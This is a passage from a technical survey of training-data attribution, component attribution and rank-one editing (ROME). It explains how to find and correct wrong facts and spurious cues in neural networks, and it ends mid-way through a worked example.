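The method requires computing one gradient per example at each of the $k$ checkpoints, plus storage. The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients are small and carry little information once the loss has flattened out. In a test on handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint.

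Methods that estimate the effect of deleting an example underrate duplicated examples, because the remaining copies compensate for the deleted one. TracIn instead credits each copy for its effect during training. However, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that some outliers have very large gradients, which lead to overestimates of their influence.

### Datamodels and TRAK

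Datamodels rely on actual retraining. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and fitted the linear regression described earlier to predict each test output from which images were present. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours. The regression's predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new random subsets. Ilyas, Park and colleagues also found that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images would make the network misclassify the image.

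Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate these scores at 100 to 1,000 times less cost. They treat the network as linear in its weights near the end of training, so that the gradient of the output plays the part of the input features in a logistic regression. A random projection shrinks each gradient to a manageable vector $\phi$, and the score of training example $i$ for a test example $z$ is

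$$\tau(z)_i = \phi(z)^\top\Big(\sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. This is again a gradient, an inverse Hessian (in approximate form) and a gradient. Park and colleagues then average over several models trained on random subsets and set the smallest scores to zero. They leave out the leverage correction because it made little difference in their tests. That may be because average leverage is roughly the length of $\phi$ divided by the number of examples, which is small when the projection is short and the training set large.

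Researchers compare attribution methods by training new models on random halves of the data and checking whether the summed scores for the examples in each half rank the models' outputs correctly. TRAK did much better on this test than TracIn or influence functions. But the test uses a rank correlation, so a method that underestimated every effect by a factor of three would get the same score. A high score is therefore evidence that a method finds the right examples, but it is little evidence that the method estimates the size of their effect correctly.

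Datamodels, and TRAK when it averages over several models, describe what a training set tends to produce, which is another limitation when editing one particular model. If that model's mistake came from the random seed, no training example explains it.

### Finding mislabelled and bias-causing examples

The usual test is to corrupt some labels and see how quickly a method finds them. The method ranks the training examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss, because other examples give the model little help in learning a wrong label. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of about 4,100 emails. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first. Garima and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared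 with less than 50% for influence functions. The researchers used only the last layer for both methods because the full Hessian required too much computation.

Self-influence finds unusual examples without using the mistake that someone wants to fix. Koh and Liang traced a specific mistake in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using records of 20,000 patients. The training data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when they measured how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the 4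 children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

The first-order formula tends to understate the influence of rare examples like these children, but it still found them. Underestimation does little harm when the aim is only to find the examples.

### Language models

Data attribution is harder to check in language models because retraining them takes so much compute. For example, the retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore built the *DATE-LM* benchmark around practical tasks, two of which involve finding the source of a fault.

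In one test by Jiao and colleagues, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. Each method's ranking of the examples is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.01. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, scored 0.627, while comparing the model's activations between texts scored 0.989. When the harmless data also included refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples but aren't, LESS fell to 0.372 and the activation comparison to 0.585. WildGuard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods were mostly detecting style. Even so, retraining without the 30 examples LESS ranked highest made the model safer.

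The other task is to trace a fact to the training examples that support it. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts, such as Microsoft with Google, so that the examples could not be found just by matching words. This is very close to finding the source of a wrong fact. The table shows the share of supporting examples that appear in the top 50.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
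|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similar activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Similar gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods. This is clearly true for Pythia, but for the largest model the best attribution method only matches comparing activations, and LESS does much worse. They left out EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, because it did not scale to 8 billion parameters in their set-up. However, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters.

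### Deleting the examples and retraining

Once the examples are known, one can delete them and retrain, apply the estimated change directly to the weights, or use them as the data for an edit. The evidence is by far the strongest for retraining.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, delete the training examples that do most harm to the worst-performing groups. They need group labels only for a small validation set. They compute TRAK scores for the validation images and average them within each group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$, the effect of training example $i$ on that group. They then combine the groups, giving more weight to those with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

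$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

D3M deletes every example with a negative $A_i$ and trains a new model on the rest, so it is not a form of model editing. It also uses far more computation than one retraining run, because the TRAK scores come from 100 models, each trained on half the data.

A variant, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels. It compares which training examples each validation image depends on, looks for the direction in which the images differ most, and splits the images into groups along that direction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In CelebA-Age, the task is to classify a face as young or old, and gender is the spurious cue. MultiNLI is the set of sentence pairs in which the word "never" is correlated with the label "contradiction".

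| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Refitting the last layer (DFR) | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| Minimising worst-group loss | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

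The gains over ordinary training are large. Differences between the other rows are less certain. Sagawa and colleagues reached 86.0% on Waterbirds by minimising worst-group loss, but the table gives 72.5% for that method. Refitting only the last layer, which uses no data attribution, does slightly better than D3M on Waterbirds. Jain and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images from the worst group and the training set only 56, which favours a method that trains on the validation images.

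Attribution picks out particular examples within the majority groups. Balancing CelebA-Age by random deletion means removing 30,000 images, while D3M required removing only about 10,000. Many of the most harmful images had wrong labels, such as people with platinum blond hair labelled as if it were grey, so part of the improvement may come from removing mislabelled images.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) traced behaviour learned by language models to pairs in the fine-tuning data. Retraining without the flagged pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on all the data.

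### Applying the estimated change directly

The influence function estimates how removing training examples would change the weights, so one can add that change to the model instead of retraining it. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) calls this "influence unlearning". It is a closed-form edit, though it usually alters every weight in the part of the network whose Hessian is available.

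*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) applies the idea to bias. It scores each training example by its influence on a measure of bias instead of on the loss, and then removes the effect of the harmful examples with one Newton-style update. It can also work from a small external dataset in which each example has a counterpart with only the protected attribute changed. Koh and Liang's formula for altering an example, as opposed to removing it, shows why such pairs are useful:

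$$\Delta \approx -\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(z_{\text{altered}},\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\right)$$

If $z$ is a gull on the ocean and $z_{\text{altered}}$ is the same gull in a forest, the parts the two gradients share cancel out, so the update mostly concerns the background. The same pairs are also used to test for a cue.

The size of the estimate matters here. In the slope example, applying the first-order change would leave the slope at 1.44, while retraining gives 1.00. The formula also assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero, as *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) does in its version for language models. Garima and colleagues doubt that deep networks often get close to a zero gradient. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats full retraining as the gold standard for such updates, and anyone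 who uses such an update should at least compare it with retraining on a smaller model.

### Using the examples in an edit

An edit needs examples of what to change and, usually, of what to preserve. Shah and colleagues' ablation edits, for instance, take a target set and a reference set. Data attribution could supply these examples, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to make editing more efficient in this way. Very little work has tested this. The obvious experiment is to run the same edit with examples chosen by attribution and with random examples from the same groups, then compare the results.

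Several studies of language models come close to using attribution to guide editing. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) turns a set of examples into edit requests by pairing each question with an answer such as "I don't know", but it starts from a given set of examples to forget. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects examples by influence and compares deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. However, it then fine-tunes on the changed data, so it doesn't test model editing. It also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of such interventions in language models.

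Other papers use attribution to guide unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning until an attribution method no longer links its answers to a particular data owner, and reports a better balance between forgetting and usefulness than earlier methods. *GUARD* (2025) and *RapidUn* (2025) also guide unlearning with attribution or influence. None of this work shows that using training examples found by attribution improves edits to wrong facts or spurious correlations.

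The most influential examples also may not be the right ones to edit with. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. In Waterbirds, the images that taught the classifier to associate forests with landbirds are mostly ordinary, correctly labeled images of landbirds in forests, so there is nothing in them to correct. Images of waterbirds on land would be more useful for editing, and they can be found with group labels alone. Attribution seems more promising for a wrong fact, because the responsible document may contain the statement that the edit has to replace.

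## Locating the components responsible

Someone who knows the wrong fact or spurious cue, and the training examples behind it, still has to choose which weights to change. Component attribution can help. Some methods change one component at a time and others change many at once, and the difference matters a lot when several components do the same job.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a GPT model retrieves a fact. The method requires running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle.

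1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which makes the model much less likely to answer Seattle.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

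Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ in the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_* \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed, though a figure in the paper's appendix implies about 6.5 points. A full trace repeats the restoration for every token and layer, so a ten-token prompt requires 480 restored runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise.

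The traces showed large effects at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the top layers, which is unsurprising because the model's output is computed from that position. The other was a new finding: the last token of the subject in the middle layers.

Restoring the stream at layer 15 also restores everything that earlier layers added to it, so a large effect shows that the information is present by layer 15 but not which layer retrieved it. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLP layers or the attention heads had added. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored the contributions of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect was 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, building up the information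 over several layers, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. Traces of two larger models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, looked similar.

This is evidence for a range of layers rather than a single one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Individual facts can also differ from the average. When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, for instance, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last word of the product's name.

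More recent studies find much the same pattern and have the same difficulty narrowing down which components are responsible. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four newer models, although recall was more spread out in the ones that generate text by filling in masked words. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced two mixture-of-experts models. In Mixtral, layer 19 had the largest effect on the facts used to choose a layer, but layer 21 did slightly better on new facts. The effect in layer 19 came from the whole set of parallel MLPs selected for the token, and the single MLP the researchers picked out did no better than a matched control. In Qwen3, one MLP did have an effect of its own.

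Tracing a single fact is less reliable than averaging over many. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts about one fact are weak evidence, but someone who wants to correct one fact may have little more evidence than that.

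### Attribution patching

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. Each replacement needs a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a 1,024-token prompt, far too many to patch one by one.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of an activation $a$, and let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change to its value in the other run. The exact effect and the estimate are

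$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate for each component multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the component's activation by the change in that activation. Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the slopes, however many components there are.

The estimate is poor when the output doesn't follow a straight line between the two values. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways for it to miss an important component:

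- **Saturated attention.** When a head already gives one token nearly all its attention, a small change to its inputs hardly affects the attention weights. The slope is close to zero, but the larger change from patching may move the attention to another token.
- **Cancellation.** A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look far smaller than it is.

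Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly and, to disrupt cancellation, repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time. They then check the highest-scoring components with activation patching. This check removes false positives but misses important components with low estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe an attention head in GPT-2 with the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

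Zhang and Wang also measured the error more broadly and tried to correct it by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. $H$ is the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation, so this term accounts for curvature in the rest of the network. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the last column, they applied the correction in five small steps.

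| Model | Task | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Choose the right one of two names | 18.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Choose the right one of two names | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Complete a fact | 41.6 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complete a fact | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Complete a fact | 60.8 | 56.9 |
| Pythia 410M | Complete a fact | 68.7 | 64.4 |

The correction nearly solves the problem for names but does little for facts. Zhang and Wang replaced the third token of each factual prompt with a random one, which may partly explain the poor result on facts. But they did the same in a task about comparing numbers, where the corrected error for Llama was only 6.5%.

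Measuring some effects exactly seems to work better for facts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched some attention heads on a few prompts, recorded how far off each estimate was, and applied the same correction to the head's average score on new prompts. This reduced the error in average scores by 75% to 79% on factual prompts. But on the task with two names, it raised the error by 52% for one of the two models, probably because the researchers chose which heads to measure by the size of their estimates, and the errors in that sample were not typical.

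### Knowledge neurons

A neuron in an MLP layer is one entry of the expanded list of numbers between the layer's two matrices. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons that express a fact by applying integrated gradients to neuron activations instead of input features. For a neuron with activation $\bar w$, the score is

$$\alpha = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\gamma$$

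where $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to $w$. As written, the formula changes one neuron and holds the others fixed, so the integral comes to $P(\bar w) - P(0)$. That is exactly the effect of ablating the neuron on its own.

A search then keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum in most of the prompts that express the fact. It starts by requiring 70% of the prompts and adjusts this threshold until two to five neurons remain. The small number is therefore not evidence that the fact is localised, because the search is designed to produce it. Better evidence comes from Dai and colleagues' finding that suppressing these neurons made the model express the fact less strongly, while amplifying them made it express the fact more strongly.

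Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, dispute that such neurons store knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Ablating the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of which words occur together.

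These edits shifted probabilities but flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are strong evidence that a few neurons seldom determine the answer, but weaker evidence about what those neurons store, because a fact stored both there and elsewhere would give the same results.

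Niu and colleagues also question the conclusions from causal tracing. The division between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared when they traced grammar, and it was missing from many traces of facts too. Since newer models do show both sites, the division probably holds for facts on average but is unreliable for any particular fact. They also tested the edit that Meng and colleagues based on their traces. Changing the located layer altered the model's answer to one form of a question, but the change did not carry over to what that answer implies. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy.

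### When two components do the same job

Suppose components A and B both carry a cue, and either one is enough for an output of 1.

| A | B | Output | Prediction from linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1.25 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0.75 |
| Off | On | 1 | 0.75 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0.25 |

Leave-one-out ablation starts with both components on and switches off one at a time. The output stays at 1 in both cases, so A and B both score 0. Linear regression uses all four rows. A's score is the average output with A on minus the average with A off, which is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. B also scores 0.5.

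An editor who relied on leave-one-out would keep both components, and the model would keep using the cue. The regression scores would lead the editor to ablate both, which would stop the model from using the cue. However, the regression also predicts that ablating A alone would lower the output by 0.5, when it would not change the output at all.

In the opposite case, the output is 1 only when A and B are both on, so ablating either one is enough to change it to 0. Leave-one-out gives each component a score of 1, but regression again gives 0.5, so the editor can't tell from the regression scores whether to ablate one component or two. Causal tracing, which restores one component in a run where both are off, reverses the leave-one-out scores, giving each component 0 here and 1 in the previous case.

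| How the score is computed | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one, keep the other | 0 | 1 |
| Restore one, with the other off | 1 | 0 |
| Regression over all four subsets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression with each component off 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The last row is closer to practice, because ablating half of a large network would usually destroy its output. If B is ablated only 5% of the time, A affects the output in only 5% of cases, so A's score falls to 0.05. Regression still detects redundant components that leave-one-out misses, but it ranks them far below an equally important component with no backup.

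Language models seem to combine both patterns when they recall facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used pairs of prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the same sentence about Bill Gates. They passed the model's representation of Merkel through a few chosen layers and used activations from the Gates prompt for the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough to recall the fact. They searched for small sets of layers that passed this test.

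In Llama 3.1 8B, the sets contained about five layers on average, so retrieving a fact usually took several layers. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring one MLP layer's contribution did almost nothing. But for 80.1% of the 2,000 facts, a second search found a different set of layers that also worked, usually a longer one that ended deeper in the network. The figure for Qwen3 8B was 82.7%. There are probably more such sets, since the search didn't try every combination. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the alternatives in an ordinary run.

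Ablating the layers in one set could therefore leave the fact accessible through another. An edit that writes a new answer may avoid this problem if it changes something every route passes through. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches directly for the set of components, up to a fixed size, with the largest joint effect.

### COAR

COAR, Shah and colleagues' method, fits the linear regression described earlier to tens of thousands of runs on the same image. Each run sets the weights of a different random subset of components to zero.

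The output is the margin of the correct class, which is its score before conversion to a probability minus the highest such score of any other class. The prediction is right when the margin is positive. Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers, including a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens.

| Network and dataset | Type of component | Components | Share ablated each time | Random ablations |
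|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Convolution filter | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Convolution filter | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

Leave-one-out would need about 22,720 runs per image for the ResNet-50, and COAR needs over four times as many. But COAR still produced more accurate scores than the alternatives when its ablations were cut by a factor of two to five, which brings its number of runs close to that of leave-one-out.

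### Testing the scores before using them

As with data attribution, one can test whether the scores predict the effects of new changes, in this case new ablations. Shah and colleagues drew random subsets $C'_1, \dots, C'_k$ that they had not used in the regression. For each subset, they predicted the output on image $z$ by adding up the scores of the components that remained on, and then ablated the subset to find the actual output $f(z, C'_j)$. The accuracy for that image is the correlation over the $k$ subsets:

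$$\rho(z) = \operatorname{corr}\Big(f(z, C'_j),\; b + \sum_{i \notin C'_j} w_i\Big)$$

For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the alternatives. Squaring these figures suggests that COAR accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in the output and leave-one-out for roughly 12%. Two methods based on integrated gradients did poorly on all three networks. COAR's scores remained predictive when more components were ablated in the test than in the regression. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated to 0.68 with 15% ablated.

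Each test on the ResNet-50 ablated about 1,136 filters together. Leave-one-out exactly measures the effect of ablating a single filter, so its low correlation means that these individual effects don't add up to the combined effect. COAR also benefits from having fit its regression to the same kind of ablations as the test used. The comparison is sensible for someone planning to ablate many components, but less relevant to an edit that changes only one.

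A high correlation does not guarantee that an edit will work. An editor ablates the components with the most extreme scores, and some of those scores are extreme because of estimation error, so the combined effect will tend to be smaller than predicted. Correlation also ignores the scale of the scores, as it does in tests of data attribution. Before relying on the scores, it makes sense to ablate a few sets of high-scoring components, each with about as many components as the edit will change, and compare the predicted and actual changes.

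Kramár and colleagues suggest a check for components that the scores have missed. They set aside the top-scoring components and patch random groups of the rest. If no group changes the output much, a large missed effect is unlikely.

### Compressed sensing

COAR uses more ablations than there are components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer by assuming that only a handful of components matter. Compressed sensing recovers a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. Theory suggests that roughly $k\log(N/k)$ measurements can be enough to find $k$ important components among $N$. For 5 attention heads out of 1,024, that is about 27, up to a constant factor.

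Bair and colleagues ablate a random subset of heads, measure the model's accuracy on a task, and repeat. They then fit a linear model with a penalty on the size of the coefficients (the Lasso), which sets most of them to zero:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2m}\big\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x\|_1$$

Here $m$ is the number of measurements, $y$ holds the measured accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each measurement. The task depends on the heads with the most negative coefficients. Results were more stable when every head was off about equally often.

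The table compares this with simpler searches for the five heads that matter most for school maths problems in Llama 3.1 8B. Each evaluation uses 100 problems.

| Search | Evaluations | Change in maths accuracy (points) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most important head, then search again | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Ablate each head once and take the top five | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
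| Compressed sensing | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered maths accuracy by 60.5 points. The effects on programming were smaller in most models, and a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity showed only weak localisation in Llama 3.1 8B. Skills may be easier to localise than knowledge, but the evidence covers only four skills and one knowledge test.

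Which heads are responsible is less certain than the drop in accuracy. With 100 evaluations, compressed sensing found on average a third of the five heads that had the largest effect when the researchers ablated each head separately, and with 300 it found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, so the rest of each list is largely noise. The researchers also used one-by-one ablation as the ground truth, although that method overlooks redundant heads.

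A component that matters for one task may also matter for others. Bair and colleagues found that ablating one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths accuracy by 81 points, more than ablating any set of heads in the table, but it also lowered programming accuracy by 63 points and general accuracy by 38. They filter out such heads, and an editor would need to do the same by scoring components on unrelated examples as well as on the behaviour to change. The heads specific to maths are necessary but not sufficient, since the model did poorly at maths when most of the other heads were off.

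### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Unit of analysis | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out ablation | One run per component | Any component | Scores redundant components at zero |
| Causal tracing | One run per token and layer, for each noise sample | Activation at one token, or a window of layers | Misses components that work only together; the peak can move with the wording |
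| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Any activation | Misses saturated and cancelling effects; large errors on facts |
| Knowledge neurons | Gradients at several activation levels for each prompt | MLP neuron | Editing the neurons often leaves the answer unchanged |
| COAR | 50,000 to 200,000 ablated runs per image in the main tests | Convolution filter or weight row | Underrates redundant components; assumes that effects add up |
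| Compressed sensing | Usually 100 to 200 evaluations on a task | Attention head | Unreliable beyond the few most important heads; can select heads that every task needs |

In a model with about a thousand attention heads, patching each head exactly on one prompt takes about a thousand runs, so attribution patching is useful despite its errors mainly for neurons or large sets of prompts. Scores from joint ablations are a better guide for ablating many components together, and COAR has the best accuracy figures for this task. Causal tracing over many examples can suggest a range of layers for a fact, but results vary too much between wordings to justify choosing a layer from a single trace.

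## Changing a stored fact in a language model

If the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject, changing one of those layers should be able to change a fact. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this. ROME uses a formula to rewrite one matrix in one layer, and many later methods build on it. It uses attribution only to choose where to make the change, and that choice is made once for each model.

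### An MLP matrix as a memory

The second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, multiplies the layer's expanded list of numbers $k$ to produce the vector $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that such layers act as memories, in which a key selects the value to retrieve. They treated each neuron separately, whereas Meng and colleagues treat the whole list $k$ as one key. For "The Space Needle", the key represents the subject and the value holds its properties, such as being in Seattle.

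A matrix can store many such pairs at once. If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

returns exactly $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, because every other term contains a product $k_i^\top k_j = 0$. Real keys overlap, so the matrix can usually only come close. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the best fit minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$ and satisfies

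$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

Overlap is also why editing one fact can disturb others. Any change to $W$ that alters the output for one key also alters it for keys that point in similar directions.

### Computing the key and the value

Using ROME starts with choosing a layer and a token. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 and the last token of the subject, because the effect of the MLP layers was centred there in their averaged traces.

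The key $k_*$ is the average input to $W$ at the chosen token across 20 short texts that begin with different random words and end with the subject. The random openings make the key less dependent on any one context. Without them, ROME's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value $v_*$ has to make the model answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent on a vector $z$ that temporarily replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. They minimise

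$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z\big(o_* \mid x_j + p\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $o_*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the factual prompt, $x_j$ is a random opening and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term raises the probability of the new answer. The second term measures how far the predictions for $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", have moved from those of the original model, and so discourages the edit from changing what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

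The second term doesn't always work. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

### Deriving the rank-one edit

The new matrix $\hat W$ should return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old associations. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

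$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

The old matrix satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Subtracting this and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so

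$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The change is the outer product of two vectors, which makes it a rank-one edit. Substituting it into the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the remaining unknown:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix returns now.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia articles. The derivation also assumes that $W$ is the best fit to its keys and values, which training doesn't guarantee. But if $V$ is defined as the current outputs of $W$, the assumption holds, and the formula finds the edit that changes those outputs least.

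The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \Lambda\,\big(k_*^\top C^{-1}k\big)$$

The change points in the direction of $\Lambda$, and its size depends on the overlap between $k$ and $k_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ shrinks the overlap in directions that many keys share and enlarges it in directions that few keys share.

### A worked example

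Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs that returns every key unchanged:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

A sample in which the key $(1,0)$ occurs four times and the key $(0,1)$ once would give this $C$. The matrix $W$ currently returns $(1,1)$ for $k_*$, so the edit must add $v_* - Wk_* = (0,2)$ to that output.

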